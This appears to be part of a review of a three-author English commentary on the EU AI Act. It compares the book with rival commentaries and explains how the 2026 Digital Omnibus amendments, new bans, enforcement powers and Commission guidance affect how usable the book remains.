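There is little evidence of how readers have received the book. A web search for "Feiler/Forgó/Nebel", as German-speaking lawyers would cite it, returns no reviews, articles or judgments, only booksellers and catalogue records. The search could easily have missed a review, since many law journals are behind paywalls. Courts have so far had few occasions to cite any commentary on the Act.

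### Three authors or eighty

The closest rival is *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2024), which Forgó co-edited with Pehlivan and Valcke for Wolters Kluwer. It also prints the Act and explains it article by article, but it was written by more than eighty people, including professors, practising lawyers, judges and regulators. Its description also lists lawyers and judges as intended readers, and adds AI developers and policymakers outside Europe. The library of the Medical University of Vienna has recommended the e-book.

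The Wolters Kluwer volume has well over 1,000 pages and covers most provisions at much greater length than Feiler, Forgó and Nebel's book. It has 19 pages on AI literacy, compared with two in the smaller book, 88 on the prohibited practices, compared with 22, and 48 on the transparency duties, compared with eight. The definitions in Article 3 are an exception, with 38 pages in the larger book and 40 in the smaller one. Feiler wrote the larger book's chapter on the definitions with Beat König, so a reader of the smaller book probably misses very little there.

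Having only three authors helps keep the commentary consistent. In the Wolters Kluwer volume, a lawyer for the company in Vienna that puts its own name on a hiring tool would read Feiler and König on the definitions, Guillaume Couneson on whether the tool is high-risk, Lutz Riede and Oliver Talhoff on rebranding, Stavros Tsipras on providers' duties and Daniel Gallagher on deployers' duties. If two of these contributors understand "provider" differently, the lawyer has to notice and decide whom to follow. Editors catch some of these contradictions, but probably not all of them in a book of that size. Three people can also agree on an update more easily than eighty can.

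The three-author book lacks the larger book's range of specialists. Els Kindt, who co-wrote the larger book's chapter on prohibited practices, has worked on the law of biometric data for many years, and no team of three can have that kind of background for every article. A large team is also more likely to include someone who disagrees with the advisers of big companies. The three-author book seems the better choice for a first answer or for a problem that runs through several articles, but a lawyer arguing in court about one disputed ban would want the larger book's 88 pages on prohibited practices.

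### The other rivals

Michèle Finck, a law professor in Tübingen, wrote the article-by-article commentary *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Oxford University Press, 2026) alone. Its introduction covers regulatory theory and geopolitics, which makes it more academic than the practical overview by Feiler, Forgó and Nebel.

Malgieri, González Fuster and colleagues' *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) is a commentary arranged by topic, accompanied by online resources with updates. It has chapters on how the Act interacts with the GDPR and the EU's laws on online platforms, a subject that has no heading of its own in Feiler, Forgó and Nebel's introduction. Wendt and Wendt's *New Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) is a short practitioner's guide meant to answer "initial questions", so it competes mainly with that introduction.

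Large commentaries have been available for longer in German. Martini and Wendehorst's *KI-VO* (2024) came out two months before the Wolters Kluwer volume, although the latter's description calls it the first book of its kind. Zankl's *KI-VO* (2025), from Vienna, adds diagrams and practical tips. Its contributors include a supreme court judge, officials from Austria's data protection authority, and people from Microsoft and a bank.

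| Book | Published | Language | Pages | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feiler and colleagues | October 2025 | English | 501 | Article by article, 3 authors |
| Pehlivan and colleagues | November 2024 | English | Over 1,000 | Article by article, more than 80 authors |
| Finck | 2026 | English | About 750 | Article by article, 1 author |
| Malgieri and colleagues | May 2026 | English | 728 | By topic, many authors |
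| *New Artificial Intelligence Act* | December 2025 | English | 355 | Practitioner's guide |
| Martini and Wendehorst | September 2024 | German | 1,178 | Article by article, 16 authors |
| Zankl | January 2025 | German | 1,112 | Commentary, 23 authors |

Some of these books share contributors, so they are not fully independent of each other. Besides Feiler and Forgó, Matthias Schmidl and Andreas Rohner of the Austrian data protection authority wrote for both the Wolters Kluwer volume and Zankl's, and Iris Eisenberger wrote for the Wolters Kluwer volume and Martini and Wendehorst's. If several commentaries agree on a point, a lawyer should check whether the same people wrote them.

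### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed amending the Act on 19 November 2025, about three weeks after the book came out, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, on 16 June 2026. The Council approved it on 29 June. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

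The European Parliament and Council explain the delay mainly by the late standards and by the slow appointment of national authorities. But they changed much more than the dates. The Omnibus amends 36 of the Act's 113 articles and adds six articles and an annex. These are the main effects on the book:

| Part of the book | Change in the law | Is the book still usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, "When does the AI Act apply?" | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | No, for high-risk systems |
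| Article 4, AI literacy | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level | Only in part |
| Article 5, prohibited practices | New bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | Yes, for the older bans |
| Article 6, high-risk systems | Narrower meaning of "safety component" | Mostly |
| Article 10, data | New Article 4a replaces paragraph 5 | Mostly |
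| Article 50, transparency | Providers of generative AI already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark its output | Mostly |
| Chapter VI, innovation | Each state has until August 2027 to open a "sandbox", where companies test AI under supervision | Mostly |
| Chapter IX, enforcement | The Commission's AI Office supervises more AI systems and has new powers | Only in part |

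Article 10(5) used to allow providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but it didn't mention deployers. Article 4a extends the permission to them. If the company in Vienna suspects that its hiring tool ranks applicants of one ethnic origin too low, it can now use such data to check, provided this is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must keep the data secure, may not pass it on and must delete it after correcting the bias. A lawyer who relied on the old wording would wrongly tell the company that the AI Act gives it no permission to process this data. Most of the conditions come from the old paragraph, however, so commentary on them should remain useful.

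The new bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 December 2026, and the commentary, from October 2025, predates them. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* connects the ban on "nudification" with the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Providers may not market a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An ordinary image generator is also banned if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. Deployers break the law only if they use a system to make such images, not if it produces one by accident. Lawyers will probably argue about what counts as "reasonable and adequate", especially for open-source models that a provider no longer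 controls.

Under the narrower definition of a safety component, software that only shortens the waiting time for a lift normally does not count, because it serves convenience and efficiency, unless its failure would endanger passengers. The Act also mostly no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Commission will instead add AI requirements to the EU's separate law on machinery. Machine manufacturers should therefore check whether the book's section on other product laws is still current before relying on it.

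#### Who enforces the Act

The book's account of enforcement is probably its most outdated part. The AI Office is now the only authority for AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group, with exceptions in areas such as regulated products, policing, banking and the courts. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

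If a company makes a language model and sells a recruitment tool based on it, the AI Office supervises that company as the provider. If an independent supplier builds a similar tool on the same model, a national authority normally supervises the supplier. In both cases, national authorities supervise an employer that only uses the tool.

Articles 75a to 75d allow the AI Office to inspect business premises, accept binding commitments from a company and impose fines. It can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. Readers should check the book's introduction on the responsible authorities against the new Article 75.

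#### What still stands

The Omnibus leaves 77 articles unchanged, including Article 9 on risk management, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 26 on deployers' duties and Article 86 on the right to an explanation. It also does not change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, so the book's commentary on that annex remains relevant.

AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, concludes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act keeps its risk-based approach. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) finds this continuity disappointing. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That seems right for the requirements, but not for the AI Office's new powers. The continuity is fairly good news for anyone who owns the book, because its longest part explains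 the requirements that Raposo criticizes. Courts will not rule on those requirements for some time, so lawyers will depend on commentaries for longer than the Act's original timetable suggested.

A newer book may not be more up to date. Finck's book is dated 2026, but its table of contents omits the new bans and all six added articles, and it gives Article 75 its old heading.

### General-purpose models and new guidance

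The Omnibus did not change the duties of providers of general-purpose models in Articles 53 to 55, the Commission's powers in Articles 88 to 94 or the fines in Article 101. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use these powers to demand documents, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The book's commentary on these articles should still match the law, but it predates any experience with enforcement.

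Much of the detail is in official guidance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines on general-purpose models, describes a test for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company may become a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission also expects providers who have not signed its code of practice to report how they comply. Orrick points out that the guidelines give no legal basis for expecting this without a specific request. The guidelines appeared in July 2025, three months before the book, so the authors may have had time to discuss them.

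The code is voluntary. European Parliament Research notes that following it does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

Other guidance came too late for the book. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July 2026, so the book's eight pages on Article 50 lack an important source. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined who inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. Much like a legal commentary, it starts with the code's wording and then considers its context and purpose. It also includes a checklist for companies.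 The study is not binding, but a provider whose practice differs from it should probably have an explanation ready.

The Commission must issue more guidance by 1 August 2027, explaining how manufacturers can combine their duties under the Act with those under other product laws. The book's second introductory chapter discusses this subject.

The publisher's page listed no second edition in April 2026, and there is no sign of a supplement on the Omnibus. The authors' English GDPR commentary had a second edition three years after the first. At the same pace, a new edition of this book would appear in 2028, when the last high-risk rules start to apply.
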